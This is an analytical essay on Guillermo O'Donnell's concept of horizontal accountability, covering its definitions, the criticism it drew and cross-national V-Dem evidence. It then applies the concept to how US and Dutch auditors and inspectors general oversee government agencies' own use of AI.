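# O'Donnell's Horizontal Accountability and the Oversight of AI Use by Governments and Developers

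## What did O'Donnell mean by horizontal accountability?

Horizontal accountability means that one state agency oversees, corrects or punishes the presumably unlawful acts of another. Auditors exercise it when they check a ministry's books, as do judges when they annul an illegal decree and legislators when they impeach a president. The Argentine political scientist Guillermo O'Donnell (1936–2011) developed the concept in the 1990s. He was already known for his studies of South American dictatorships and the transitions that ended them. According to Mainwaring's *Tribute to Guillermo O'Donnell* (2011), he turned in the late 1980s to the severe defects of the democracies that followed.

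O'Donnell's concept addressed a defect in countries where elections were fair but presidents ignored courts, legislatures and auditors. In *Delegative Democracy* (1994), he described regimes in which whoever wins the presidency claims a right to govern as he or she thinks best until the term ends. Such a president is not bound by campaign promises and regards courts and congress as a nuisance. His cases included Argentina, Brazil, Peru, the Philippines and South Korea. All were polyarchies, the political scientist Robert Dahl's word for countries with free and fair competitive elections and the freedoms these need. The press and the parties could usually criticise the president, and courts occasionally blocked an unconstitutional policy. But courts and other state institutions had little or no regular power to question and punish the president's actions.

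Many people saw nothing wrong in this. O'Donnell's fuller conference paper, published in Spanish as *Rendición de cuentas horizontal y nuevas poliarquías* (1997), includes a survey he ran in greater São Paulo in 1991. In it, 57 per cent of respondents fully agreed, and another 16 per cent partly agreed, that instead of political parties the country needed people to follow one capable and determined man who would unite the nation. He also recalls an Argentine Supreme Court judge who, when he had to answer for the court's deference to President Carlos Menem, replied that Menem embodied the will of the people, so the court had no business interfering with his policies.

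### Vertical accountability and its limits

O'Donnell uses "vertical accountability" to mean the accountability that officials owe to citizens. Voters exercise it when they reward or punish a government at the polls. He also includes the freedoms of speech, press and association, which let citizens make demands and denounce wrongdoing by elected and unelected officials between elections.

He doubted that this was enough. Elections are held only every few years, and in most of the new polyarchies parties were unsettled, voters were volatile and governments reversed their policies suddenly. In *Accountability horizontal* (2001, published in English in 2003), O'Donnell adds, following Bernard Manin, Adam Przeworski and Susan Stokes, that a government makes thousands of decisions that affect people's welfare, while citizens have only the vote to control them. Press exposure is also flawed. O'Donnell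 observed in 1997 that where no state agency investigates, the media become substitute courts. Some guilty officials escape the penalty a real court would have imposed, while innocent ones lose their reputations without a fair trial.

### The definition of 1998

O'Donnell (1998), in *Horizontal Accountability in New Democracies*, made horizontal accountability depend on state agencies "that are legally empowered—and factually willing and able—to take actions" against "possibly unlawful actions or omissions by other agents or agencies of the state". The agencies' actions can range from "routine oversight to criminal sanctions or impeachment".

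The overseer must itself be a state agency. Journalists and civic groups can expose abuses, and O'Donnell valued them, but he classed their work as vertical accountability. Other scholars soon called it societal accountability. The agency must also have legal authority over the matter. It does not need the power to punish, since routine oversight counts, and an agency may act by prompting another, often a court, to step in.

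The agency must also be willing and able to use its authority in practice. O'Donnell was writing about a region with some of the world's oldest and least effective constitutions, where many officials treated formal rules as obstacles to get around, so he thought a statute alone proved little. He added that the overseer needs "sufficient de facto autonomy" from the agency it oversees. Besides a clause in its founding law, the overseer needs boundaries that other officials respect and that someone else is ready to defend when a minister or president crosses them.

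Finally, horizontal accountability targets presumably unlawful acts or omissions by another state agency, including failures to enforce the law. Suspicion is enough to start the process. Lawful policies are not covered, even if they are foolish or unpopular, and neither is wrongdoing by private parties unless officials knowingly allow it.

In 2001 O'Donnell narrowed horizontal accountability to steps that one state agency takes against another on legal grounds, with the explicit purpose of preventing, cancelling, repairing or punishing a presumed illegality. State agencies constantly bargain with, restrain and take account of one another, and this definition excludes most of those interactions. For example, a congress exercises horizontal accountability when it opens an inquiry into money that the president spent without authority, but not when it holds up the budget to win a concession from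 the president, which is bargaining.

This is also why he leaves out central banks. An independent central bank limits what a government can do, but it does so by narrowing the choice of lawful policies, not by responding to suspected breaches of law, as his definition requires. Dictatorships can accept such restraints too, so he calls them "regime neutral", and in the 1997 text he cites Pinochet's Chile and Suharto's Indonesia to warn against the idea that only democracies can make them credible. Waldrauch (1998) records in *Institutionalizing Horizontal Accountability* that the organisers of the Vienna conference for which O'Donnell wrote that text counted central banks among the "agencies of restraint" and gave them a session of their own. Their definition allowed a body to qualify by restraining a government's economic policy.

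### Three traditions, and two kinds of violation

O'Donnell saw no natural reason for people in power to accept such checks. He traced the checks that do exist to three traditions, which polyarchies combine in varying proportions.

The democratic tradition comes from Athens, where the people could decide any matter they saw fit, unrestricted by private rights. Someone who applies only this idea to an elected president will struggle to see why judges or auditors should obstruct the majority's choice. The liberal tradition grew out of feudal Europe, and its classic authors are Locke and Montesquieu. Liberals hold that no power may violate certain rights, and they want a state strong enough to protect those rights but too limited to invade them. The republican tradition comes from Rome and the medieval Italian cities. It treats public office as a duty and requires those who govern to obey the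 law even more strictly than ordinary citizens do. All three traditions support the rule of law, but the idea of boundaries that a ruler must not cross came from the liberal and republican ones. O'Donnell argued that in many new polyarchies these two had far less influence than the democratic tradition.

In his later article, however, O'Donnell credits the Athenians with very short terms of office, inspections of officials' conduct after they left their posts, ostracism, and severe penalties for anyone who proposed measures against the city's basic laws. He describes most of the early democratic and republican devices as horizontal. His criticism that democrats neglect such checks therefore applies better to the modern, president-centred reading of democracy than to Athens.

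The traditions also lead people to worry about different offences. Encroachment, in O'Donnell's terms, occurs when one state agency trespasses on the lawful authority of another, as when a president legislates by decree on a matter the constitution reserves to congress. Corruption, a term he admits to using loosely, occurs when an official obtains illegal advantages for himself or his associates. Liberals fear encroachment as a threat to freedom and have little to say about corruption. Republicans condemn both. Athenian-style democrats do not object to encroachment as such, but they expect officials to act for the good of all and to decide in the open, which discourages corruption. O'Donnell thought this might explain why the public in new polyarchies tolerated presidents who overrode other institutions but was much less patient with presidents who stole.

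O'Donnell considered encroachment the greater danger in the long run. Corruption weakens a polyarchy, but systematic encroachment abolishes it by leaving power with one agency that no other can stop. Encroachment is also a greater obstacle to establishing independent agencies. He added that long-established polyarchies have much more corruption than encroachment, but he called this opinion "admittedly impressionistic" and gave no figures. His argument about how each offence affects other institutions is better.

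Over years of conversations in several countries, O'Donnell met officials who were trying to serve some public good and thought it common sense that they could also help their families and friends along the way, so he did not blame mainly crooks. In the 1997 text, he describes an Argentine senator, widely regarded as one of the most upright, who was accused of letting a businessman of doubtful reputation pay for his family's haircuts. The senator denied it and explained that the barber charged his family nothing because he had found the barber a job.

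### Why a single agency rarely succeeds

An auditor or ombudsman can publish a damning report and stir up public opinion, but it normally takes a court, or a legislature prepared to impeach, to annul a contract or remove an official. O'Donnell thought this point important and "seldom noticed". He concluded that effective horizontal accountability comes from networks of agencies, including the high courts, that are committed to the rule of law.

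O'Donnell explained in 1997 why the courts stand at the top. In a constitutional state, every official decision must rest on law, and the legal system has to "close", meaning that some body can give a final ruling that binds everyone. An absolute monarch or a military junta, by contrast, can always act outside the law. If the highest judges will not rule against a president, the findings of every agency below them lose much of their force.

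Such a network is easy to break because each member needs its own motive to act, and a president can neutralize the members one at a time, as Menem, Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Boris Yeltsin in Russia skillfully did. An executive that weakens its overseers immediately gains freedom of action, even if it might gain more power in the long run by submitting to them, while an overseer's gain from confronting the executive is far from obvious. O'Donnell looked for a remedy in James Madison's design for the US constitution. Following Manin's reading, he points out that Madison and his allies gave each branch some power over the work of the others, and that this overlap made each branch better able to defend itself than a strict separation would have.

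### Balance agencies and mandated agencies

The 2001 article distinguishes two kinds of overseer within the network. Balance agencies are the executive, the legislature and the judiciary when they check one another. Mandated agencies ("asignadas" in the Spanish text) are bodies such as audit offices, ombudsmen and comptrollers, which governments set up to watch for particular kinds of wrongdoing by officials. O'Donnell writes that almost every country added mandated agencies after finding that the three branches were poor overseers in four respects. The advantages of mandated agencies correspond fairly closely to those four weaknesses.

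| | Balance agencies | Mandated agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | They react to a presumed breach, so they act intermittently | They can take the initiative and work continuously |
| Manner | They create dramatic, visible and costly conflicts at the top of the state | They can prevent or deter illegal acts |
| Perceived motive | People often see them as partisan | They can appeal to professional standards |
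| Fit to the task | They are too blunt for increasingly complex agencies and policies | They can build the skills to examine complex policies |

The conflicts are sharpest in presidential systems, where the president and the legislature can both claim to speak for the voters. Yet O'Donnell warns against treating mandated agencies as a substitute. Their advantages hold "in principle", and they still rely on the courts to finish what they begin. If a president neutralises an audit office created by law, the office misses offences and the public also loses faith in agencies of this kind.

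O'Donnell notes that these agencies are hard to rate because part of their value lies in what officials do not do for fear of detection, and he concedes that there are no data on this. An agency may be a success if it punishes hardly anyone because there is little to punish, or if it uncovers and punishes grave offences at the top of the state. The number of sanctions alone is therefore not enough to judge an agency. Too many checks can also leave a government unable to decide anything, so more oversight is not always better.

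### An audit office finds illegal spending

Suppose a national audit office finds that a transport ministry paid a contractor for a road without the public tender the law requires. The office is a state agency, so the case meets the first condition. If a newspaper had found this instead, it would have been vertical accountability until a state agency took up the matter.

The office also needs legal authority to inspect this ministry's contracts and demand its files. If the road money passed through a state company that the audit law exempts, the inquiry stops. The payment must also be presumably unlawful. If the minister had a legal power to waive the tender, the office has no illegality to pursue, even if the price is scandalous.

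The office may have every power it needs and still do nothing. Its head may ignore the finding in the hope of a post in the next cabinet. Or the staff may be willing, but if they are three accountants with several hundred contracts to read, they would probably never have noticed the missing tender. Besides being willing and able, the office needs autonomy, because a capable and determined auditor will not last long if the minister under investigation can cut the office's budget or have its head dismissed.

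Even a published report may not lead to any sanction. A prosecutor has to bring a case and a court has to rule on it, or a legislature has to act against the minister. If the prosecutor owes the job to the president and the president's party controls the legislature, the report leads only to brief news coverage and a slight loss of public trust in the government.

### What O'Donnell proposed

O'Donnell's 1998 article ends with suggestions that he calls "modest and scarcely original". He would give opposition parties with reasonable electoral support an important role in directing the agencies that investigate corruption. He wants audit offices to have highly professional staff, adequate funds from an independent source, and protection from political interference, and he wants similar steps for the judiciary.

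O'Donnell trusted none of these devices very far, and he explained why more frankly in the 1997 version. An opposition may be no better than the government, and may use its seat on an investigating body for blackmail. Audit offices can be corrupted too, and moving control of their budgets from the executive to congress may not protect them, because congress may be just as keen to neutralise them. Judges in Brazil had won a great deal of autonomy and used it to award themselves very high salaries, with no visible improvement in their work. He still thought such bodies were worth having, preferably with overlapping powers, because many new polyarchies had none that worked.

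O'Donnell's other proposals concern the conditions these agencies work in. He wants officials to treat the weak and poor decently, which he considers perhaps the hardest task. He wants domestic media and civic groups to apply persistent pressure, since governments can dismiss foreign critics as meddlers. He also wants bodies independent of the government to collect and publish statistics, using indicators and methods chosen by a pluralist group and not by the government alone. Costa Rica already had something close to this in the annual *Estado de la Nación* report, which the ombudsman sponsored with the universities and various social organisations.

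In a note to the 1997 text, O'Donnell relates his problem to a distinction that scholars of the US Congress draw between "police patrols", meaning permanent monitoring, and "fire alarms", where an agency responds to outsiders' complaints. These scholars tend to regard alarms as more efficient. O'Donnell found the distinction suggestive but suspected that both methods require agencies that already have the power to act. In the countries he studied, the first task was to create such agencies and make them strong enough to be willing to answer an alarm.

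## What do critics dispute, and what does the evidence on countries show?

### Who guards the guardians?

O'Donnell wanted courts and audit offices strong enough to stand up to a president, but in most countries voters can neither choose nor remove judges and auditors. Waldrauch records that at the Vienna conference in 1997 the political scientist Juan Linz warned against overemphasising such bodies, because they do not answer to the public. He thought that, apart from free and fair elections, all that matters for democratic accountability is whether a legislature can hold the government to account. The conference organisers saw the same difficulty, since an overseer needs protection from the public as well as from the officials it watches, which raises the question of who oversees the overseer.

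O'Donnell conceded in 2001 that the problem has no permanent solution. People rationally want both a government powerful enough to solve common problems and protection from that power, but these wishes contradict each other. Appointing someone to control the powerful does not remove the danger, because that person's motives are suspect too. In his view, no country has found a lasting balance, and all of them swing between demanding decisive leaders and demanding strong barriers against government.

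In *Post-Communist Democracy and the Problem of Accountability*, Bernhard (2019) argues that looking for an ultimate guardian outside the system is dangerous, because any loss of self-restraint by that authority "contains the seeds of dictatorship". He argues that the major actors in a liberal democracy hold one another to the law.

A bolder reply to Linz is that courts can check governments because nobody elects their judges. Pasquino (2015), in *The New Separation of Powers*, points out that Madison divided lawmaking among the two houses of Congress and the president without imagining that one party could capture all three. Constitutional judges usually serve for life or cannot be reappointed, so they have no voters to please. Elected politicians can still respond to their rulings by amending the constitution or passing a similar law. Like O'Donnell, Pasquino thinks that some court must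 make the final decision, because few people would go to court if no dispute could end.

All this depends on the judges' independence, which a government can destroy. Couso (2017), in *On 'Horizontal' and 'Vertical' Accountability in Present-Day Latin America*, recalls that Evo Morales's party in Bolivia co-opted the Constitutional Court so it would let him run for re-election indefinitely.

### Equal powers, and bodies outside the state

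Philippe Schmitter, another participant in Vienna, held that horizontal accountability involves actors with more or less equal powers. O'Donnell's definition does not require this, and adding the requirement would exclude most ombudsmen and audit offices, which are much weaker than the ministries they inspect. Peruzzotti and Smulovitz (2006), in *Social Accountability*, take "horizontal" to mean that the control operates within the state, and "vertical" to mean that it comes from outside. On this reading, an auditor needs independence and legal authority, but not power equal to the minister's. Auditors' relative weakness helps to explain why O'Donnell wanted courts and legislatures to back them up.

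Schmitter also criticised studying state and non-state bodies separately. According to Waldrauch, he argued that the networks that secure accountability reach beyond the state, and gave the example of Austrian organisations with powers of self-government. O'Donnell later acknowledged, without naming Schmitter, that the boundary between public and private had blurred and that many zones were now a mix of both. He kept the distinction because people on the public side can call on the state's power of coercion, which must not violate the rights of people on the private side.

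That is a good reason to treat a ministry differently from a trade association, but it does not settle every case. The Vienna programme included a paper on the European Court of Human Rights, which rules on the conduct of governments but is not an agency of any one state. O'Donnell's wording, read strictly, excludes the court, although its work closely resembles what he describes.

### Are checks only an add-on to elections?

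Erika Moreno, Brian Crisp and Matthew Shugart gave elections a much larger role. In a passage O'Donnell quotes, they wrote that horizontal bodies would be unnecessary if voters could and did punish elected officials' misconduct. O'Donnell replied that they treated these bodies as an add-on to elections and expected too much of voters. He again relied on Manin, Przeworski and Stokes, who held that a single vote is too weak a control even if voters are well informed, know who is responsible for what, and can vote out a bad government. According to Peruzzotti and Smulovitz's summary of their work, Manin, Przeworski and Stokes also observed that voters cannot coordinate, so nobody can tell from an election result whether voters were judging the past or choosing for the future.

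This is a convincing answer to the claim that ideal elections would make auditors and judges unnecessary. In a 2004 revision of the article, O'Donnell kept the argument about the single vote but cut the passage attacking his three critics over it.

The critics also made a causal argument, which the point about the single vote does not answer. Following Madison, they held that checks work when the ambitions of different officials conflict. If electoral rules do not bring different interests into the legislature, its members have little reason to confront the president. As Peruzzotti and Smulovitz report, the three critics therefore blamed Latin America's weak horizontal accountability on defective vertical accountability. They wanted to reform how parties select candidates, how voters elect legislators and how politicians fill posts in autonomous agencies.

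O'Donnell agreed that the region needed fundamental party and electoral reform. He accepted that elections come first logically, since a country without fair elections is not a democracy. But he denied that this made them more important in practice, and he thought the most important effects would come from interactions between the different kinds of accountability.

### Pressure from citizens and the press

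In *Societal Accountability in Latin America*, Smulovitz and Peruzzotti (2000) criticized recent studies of the region's democracies for overlooking civil society. They define societal accountability as the control that citizens' associations, social movements and the media exercise over officials by exposing wrongdoing and prompting state watchdogs to act. These groups need neither a majority nor a constitutional office. They can act at any time and pursue a single official or policy, while a voter has to judge a whole government at once. But most of their sanctions are symbolic, such as public disgrace.

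Peruzzotti and Smulovitz (2002), in *Civil society, the media and internet as tools for creating accountability*, distinguish three methods: legal claims before courts or control agencies, mobilisation, and exposure in the media. Some of their cases were clear successes. In Argentina, the scandal over an army conscript's death after abuse by his superiors led to the end of the draft. In Mexico, civic groups formed Alianza Cívica in 1994 to observe elections, and the 1996 electoral code incorporated most of its demands. In Peru, Foro Democrático collected two million signatures for a referendum to block Fujimori's re-election, but the legislature ignored them.

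The Peruvian failure fits a warning O'Donnell gave in 1998. He wrote that where no state agency can investigate and assign responsibility, protest and press coverage may only turn the public against the government, or even against democracy.

O'Donnell welcomed the concept of societal accountability and said that it improved on his own remarks about how vertical and horizontal accountability affect each other. An alert society gives an auditor information, support and a political incentive to take on a powerful offender. An auditor who seems willing to fight encourages citizens to bring complaints. Auditors and courts also publish facts that voters and campaigners would otherwise never see. O'Donnell could easily accept the idea because Smulovitz and Peruzzotti classed societal accountability as vertical, which left horizontal accountability to state agencies alone.

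### Lawful harm, and too much checking

Linz also complained that talk of horizontal accountability might lump criminal abuses of power together with failures of political responsibility. O'Donnell avoids this by limiting the concept to presumably unlawful acts, but that leaves a large gap. If a government lawfully closes half of a country's rural clinics and many patients die, horizontal accountability offers no remedy.

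Peruzzotti and Smulovitz would call this a matter of political accountability, which concerns whether policy responds to what voters want, rather than legal accountability, which concerns whether officials obey the law. Their own concept, societal accountability, does not fill the gap either, because they describe it as an effort to make governments legally accountable. Elections and ordinary parliamentary opposition have to fill it. There is a case for leaving it to them, because Linz's objection to unelected auditors and judges would be much stronger if they could punish policies merely for being harmful.

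Some scholars think that courts in Latin America have gone too far. Luna and Vergara (2016), in *Delegative Democracy Revisited*, find that powerful presidents are eroding horizontal accountability in several of the region's democracies, but that in others it has grown stronger while vertical accountability has weakened. Couso gives Chile as an example. He argues that the conservative majority on its Constitutional Court has become an instrument of right-wing parties and business associations, and that it threatens the ability of most Chileans to decide key policies through their representatives. He warns of a "government of the judges". His short column does not examine any of the court's rulings, so it cannot show whether the judges stretched the constitution or enforced one that many Chileans disliked.

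O'Donnell had already granted that excessive checking leads to deadlock. But he added that presidents who escape legal checks still run into strong opponents. Those contests depend on raw power rather than legal rules, and they can paralyse a government just as badly.

### How V-Dem measures accountability

These disputes rest largely on examples from a few countries. Researchers can now compare nearly all countries since 1900 using data from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. Its staff ask country experts to rate how political institutions work in practice, then use a statistical model to combine the ratings. In *Constraining Governments*, Lührmann, Marquardt and Mechkova (2020) used the ratings to build separate indices of vertical, horizontal and diagonal accountability. They call pressure from the media and civil society "diagonal"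 rather than "social" because its success ultimately depends on other institutions.

The horizontal index has four parts.

| Part | What the indicators cover |
|---|---|
| Courts | Whether the high court and the lower courts are independent, and whether the government complies with their rulings |
| Legislature | Whether it questions officials and investigates the executive in practice |
| Other bodies | Whether an ombudsman or similar body investigates the executive |
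| The executive itself | Whether it respects the constitution |

A country without a legislature cannot have legislative oversight, so the model also takes into account whether one exists.

Lührmann and colleagues cite O'Donnell and, like him, care about what institutions do in practice. Unlike him, they count evaluating a government's performance as accountability, along with preventing illicit conduct, so a parliament can raise its country's score by questioning ministers about lawful policies. But they look only at checks on the executive, while O'Donnell's concept also covers unlawful acts by legislators, judges and local officials.

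The index covers all of O'Donnell's mandated agencies with a single indicator, so it cannot show whether a country has a strong audit office and a weak ombudsman. No indicator tracks whether an auditor's findings reach a court, which O'Donnell thought essential. The indicator for the executive's own conduct may capture some of the deterrence for which O'Donnell had no data, but a president who would have obeyed the constitution anyway also raises the score.

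The two approaches differ most over dictatorships. O'Donnell regarded authoritarian rulers as hostile to every kind of accountability. Yet Lührmann and colleagues report that Iran's comparatively strong oversight bodies gave it a relatively high score on the horizontal index in 2016, although its overall accountability was low. Bangladesh, by contrast, had little horizontal accountability, but its civil society was strong enough to bring its diagonal score close to the world average.

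### Which kind develops first?

Walsh's V-Dem policy brief *Political Accountability* (2020) summarises a study that is relevant to the argument between O'Donnell and his electoral critics. Valeriya Mechkova, Anna Lührmann and Staffan Lindberg studied the order in which the kinds of accountability develop. They compared 35 indicators across 173 countries from 1900 to 2012, and added later years for some countries.

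For each indicator, they took all the cases in which it had reached its highest level and noted the lowest level of every other indicator in those cases. They left out the most extreme 5 per cent of observations so that a few odd cases would not decide the result. Then they added up the minimum levels. For example, if no country had a fully independent high court without fairly clean elections, that minimum adds to the high court's total. The total measures how well other institutions were at least working where a given institution matured, so a high total means that it has matured only where many others already worked well.

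Almost all the indicators of vertical accountability in practice had totals between 5 and 27. The three most powerful horizontal checks had totals of 54, 57 and 62. These are an independent high court, a legislature that investigates the executive, and effective oversight by bodies such as comptrollers and ombudsmen. Most of the diagonal indicators fell in between. The broad pattern held in different regions and both before and after the Cold War ended.

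There were exceptions. Fully independent election authorities came later than other parts of vertical accountability. Some horizontal institutions, including legislatures that control their own resources, matured fairly early, perhaps because they do not immediately constrain a government.

Mechkova and her colleagues explain the order by how much each kind of accountability threatens a government. Voters can remove a government, but only every few years and often with poor information. Journalists can uncover its secrets but cannot punish it. A strong legislature or high court can uncover its secrets and punish it at any time, so a government has good reason to resist strengthening these institutions for as long as possible. Clean elections make it harder to resist, because they bring in legislators who do not owe their seats to the government and who need achievements to show their voters.

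This is close to what Moreno, Crisp and Shugart argued. The order of development fits their argument but does not prove it. The study is descriptive and does not examine outside influences, such as economic growth or foreign pressure, which might improve elections first and courts later without one causing the other. Walsh goes further than the evidence allows in stating that vertical accountability "must be present and robust" before the other kinds can reach high levels. No country has yet reached those levels without robust vertical accountability, but that does not show that it is impossible.

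The order also describes when institutions reach their highest level, and they may start to improve in a different order. In South Africa, according to Lührmann and colleagues, horizontal accountability began to improve in 1984, when the apartheid government attempted reforms from above. Diagonal accountability followed in 1990, and vertical accountability reached higher levels only after the 1994 elections. So reformers do not have to wait for clean elections before strengthening a court or an audit office. Mechkova and her colleagues left the decline of accountability to later research, so their results do not show which checks fail first when a democracy weakens.

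In a study that Walsh describes, Håvard Hegre, Michael Bernhard and Jan Teorell examined military conflicts between states that caused at least one death. They found that horizontal accountability and an active civil society did more than elections to prevent such conflicts, and suggested that this is because courts, legislatures and associations can restrain a government at all times. That supports O'Donnell's view that voters need help between elections, although countries with strong courts and legislatures may also be more peaceful for other reasons.

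## How well do auditors and inspectors general check governments' own use of AI?

Writers on government AI seldom use O'Donnell's term, although many discuss the kind of check he meant. Peterson (2026) comes close in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*. He asks how procedures that expose unlawful official acts might fail after a change of government, and draws on the same research on "police patrols" and "fire alarms" that O'Donnell mentioned in 1997. Auditors measure departments against statutes, White House guidance and management standards. They do not claim to apply O'Donnell's conditions, but their reports contain much of the evidence needed to do so.

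Auditors and inspectors general have many government uses of AI to check. According to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026), US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 as "high-impact". The White House budget office defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people, such as effects on their health or legal position.

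### The Pentagon's office for responsible AI

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the executive branch and reports to Congress. A Senate report on the 2025 defence bill called on GAO to review how the Defense Department carries out and oversees "Responsible AI", its policy for making AI systems safe and trustworthy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) reports 378 AI uses in the department. The examples GAO examined include automatic target recognition.

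A small Responsible AI Division inside the department's chief AI office coordinates the policy. Officials told GAO that the division had to speed up AI adoption by building trust through testing and monitoring, while also streamlining policy and regulatory barriers. In August 2025 the department moved the chief AI office down a level, so its head now reports to an under secretary instead of the deputy secretary of defence.

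Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post that quotes GAO's findings at length, adds that officials thought they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during the reorganisation. The council in which the armed services discuss shared problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still has no charter. Officials from four parts of the department said collaboration would have eased difficulties they had in those months. By April 2026 the department had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for Responsible AI.

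GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI use each. Nine had set up oversight bodies or taken steps towards doing so. But EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* reports that in four of the ten cases, respondents said no requirements matched the department's Responsible AI principles, and in three they were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output. Ten self-reported cases cannot show how common such gaps are among the other 368, and GAO warns against generalising from them.

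GAO recommended that the chief AI office give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs. The department agreed to both recommendations in an email, but that is weak evidence that it will act. It had partly agreed to three recommendations in an earlier GAO audit of its AI workforce, and according to Bot Mutiny, GAO's earlier recommendations on AI staffing and collaboration were still open in May 2026.

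The Responsible AI Division hardly counts as an overseer under O'Donnell's conditions. It is part of the department it monitors, which decides whether to fill its posts, and it has to promote the technology as well as check it. It would therefore lack autonomy even if all ten of its posts were filled.

GAO does much better. It is a separate state agency with legal authority to audit the department, does not depend on the Pentagon for money, and had the will and staff to complete a two-year audit. But it can only recommend changes. Most of what it found was also poor management rather than presumed illegality, since a council can stop meeting and an office can leave jobs unfilled without breaking any law. Under O'Donnell's narrow 2001 definition, most of this audit was not horizontal accountability, though it would count under the broader definition that Lührmann and colleagues use.

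Congress could make such neglect unlawful by passing a statute that requires the department to staff the division and test certain systems before using them. GAO's next audit could then report a presumed illegality. Congress could also forbid spending on any system that had not passed its tests. GAO has already suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out the earlier recommendations.

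A court could annul a decision or order the department to comply, but only if such a law existed and someone harmed by a breach of it sued. This will seldom happen with military AI, because a person wrongly identified by a classified targeting system is unlikely to know the system exists. Pressure on the Pentagon will probably have to come from Congress.

### Agencies that rate their own risks

An inspector general audits and investigates a government department from within, with independence guaranteed by law. The inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national hospital system, has produced the most revealing recent AI audit. In VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), inspectors examined two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which the department lets staff use with patients'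 health information. They interviewed officials, read internal documents, searched the system where staff report medical errors, and reviewed 135 prompts that employees had shared with one another. Of these prompts, 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing patient notes.

The department already had a purpose-built tool, Ambient AI Scribe, that listens to appointments and drafts notes. It classed that tool as high-impact, which required testing before use, continuous monitoring and human oversight. It did not class the chat tools the same way, although staff were using them for much the same work. VA's AI leaders compared the chat tools to search engines. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text that a clinician may paste into a medical record.

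The inspectors found no mention of AI in the error-reporting system, which receives about 180,000 submissions a year. But the system had no category for AI, and VA could not tell which records a chat tool had helped to write, so a harmful AI error would have looked like any other mistake. The inspectors did not measure how often the tools make errors at VA. They cited outside research on AI-written clinical notes that found a fabrication rate of 1.5 per cent, with 44 per cent of the fabrications serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

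In January 2026, before their final report, the inspectors issued VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a short warning that the department's health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of these tools. They sent it to the department, six congressional committees and GAO. VA then gave its patient safety centre a place on the committee that assesses AI, and the centre began planning an AI category for error reports. The final report in June made three recommendations. VA accepted two outright and the first, on defining permissible clinical uses, "in principle", with a target date of April 2027 for all three. An overseer with no power to punish got some results within months, but clinicians may use the tools for more than a year after the warning before the main safeguards are in place.

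The VA case also shows how hard it can be to say whether an agency has broken a rule. In its 2025 memorandum on AI, the budget office tells agencies to remove needless bureaucracy and to manage the risks of high-impact uses. A VA leader relied on the first instruction when speaking of pushing risk management "down to the lowest reasonable level", while the inspectors relied on the second. The inspectors did not accuse anyone of acting unlawfully and state that their findings do not establish legal liability.

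The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) came closer to finding a breach. Its September 2026 report on the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax service, dealt with the same memorandum. Bracken (2026) reports in *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* that TIGTA examined the records for five AI uses and interviewed programme managers and data scientists. The staff said they had checked data quality, but four of the five uses had no testing documents. The managers admitted that better records would probably improve their risk decisions, but they had not made them a priority.

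Five cases are too few to give a rate for the whole agency. Staff may have done the tests despite the missing paperwork, but without it nobody outside the team can confirm that they did. The IRS agreed to standardise its checks, and said it had already done so. It also promised to complete impact assessments for the high-impact systems it was already using, some of which had gone into service without completed assessments. *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that TIGTA had found a related weakness in July, when it judged the agency's data on its chatbots' performance too unreliable to show whether they were working effectively.

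Auditors in the Netherlands have described why agencies judge their own systems generously. According to DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024), official algorithms played a central role in the childcare benefit scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of people of fraud. The government afterwards set up a public register of algorithms, the article reports. For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations about their AI. They reported 433 systems, of which only 5 per cent were in the register. For more than half of the systems, the organisations said they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks.

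Most of these systems were probably harmless. Many were experiments, and 88 per cent of the organisations used three or fewer. But the organisations rated each system's risk themselves, and a "minimal risk" rating spared them the stricter requirements. In the Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024), vice-president Ewout Irrgang says this gives them an incentive to rate risks too low, and he asks for some form of outside control. VA's treatment of its chat tools fits his description, although the inspectors attributed it to a flawed analogy and a wish to move quickly.

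The Dutch auditors, like the American ones, depend on the government to act on their recommendations. The Netherlands Court of Audit reported in 2023 that ministers or state secretaries had acted on 71 per cent of its recommendations across all subjects. That is a respectable figure for a body that can only advise, but it does not show how many of those actions solved the problem.

### How secure are the inspectors general?

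The independence of American inspectors general rests on the Inspector General Act of 1978, as amended. Separate laws protect the independence of the Comptroller General, who heads GAO.

| | Inspector general of a large department | Comptroller General |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The president, with the Senate's consent | The president, with the Senate's consent, after a congressional commission suggests names; one 15-year term |
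| Money | Congress votes it, and the president's budget must show how much the inspector general asked for | Congress votes it as part of the legislature's own budget |
| Removal | The president, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons | Congress, by impeachment or joint resolution |
| After a finding | Recommends changes, and must report suspected crimes to the attorney general | Recommends changes to agencies and to Congress |

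A department head cannot normally stop an inspector general's audit. The defence secretary can stop one that involves matters such as operational plans or intelligence, but must then give Congress the reasons. Inspectors general also choose most of their own subjects. TIGTA (2025) says it considers, among other things, its previous findings, requests from Congress, and input from IRS and Treasury leaders. Consulting the managers of the audited agency is sensible as long as they cannot veto a subject.

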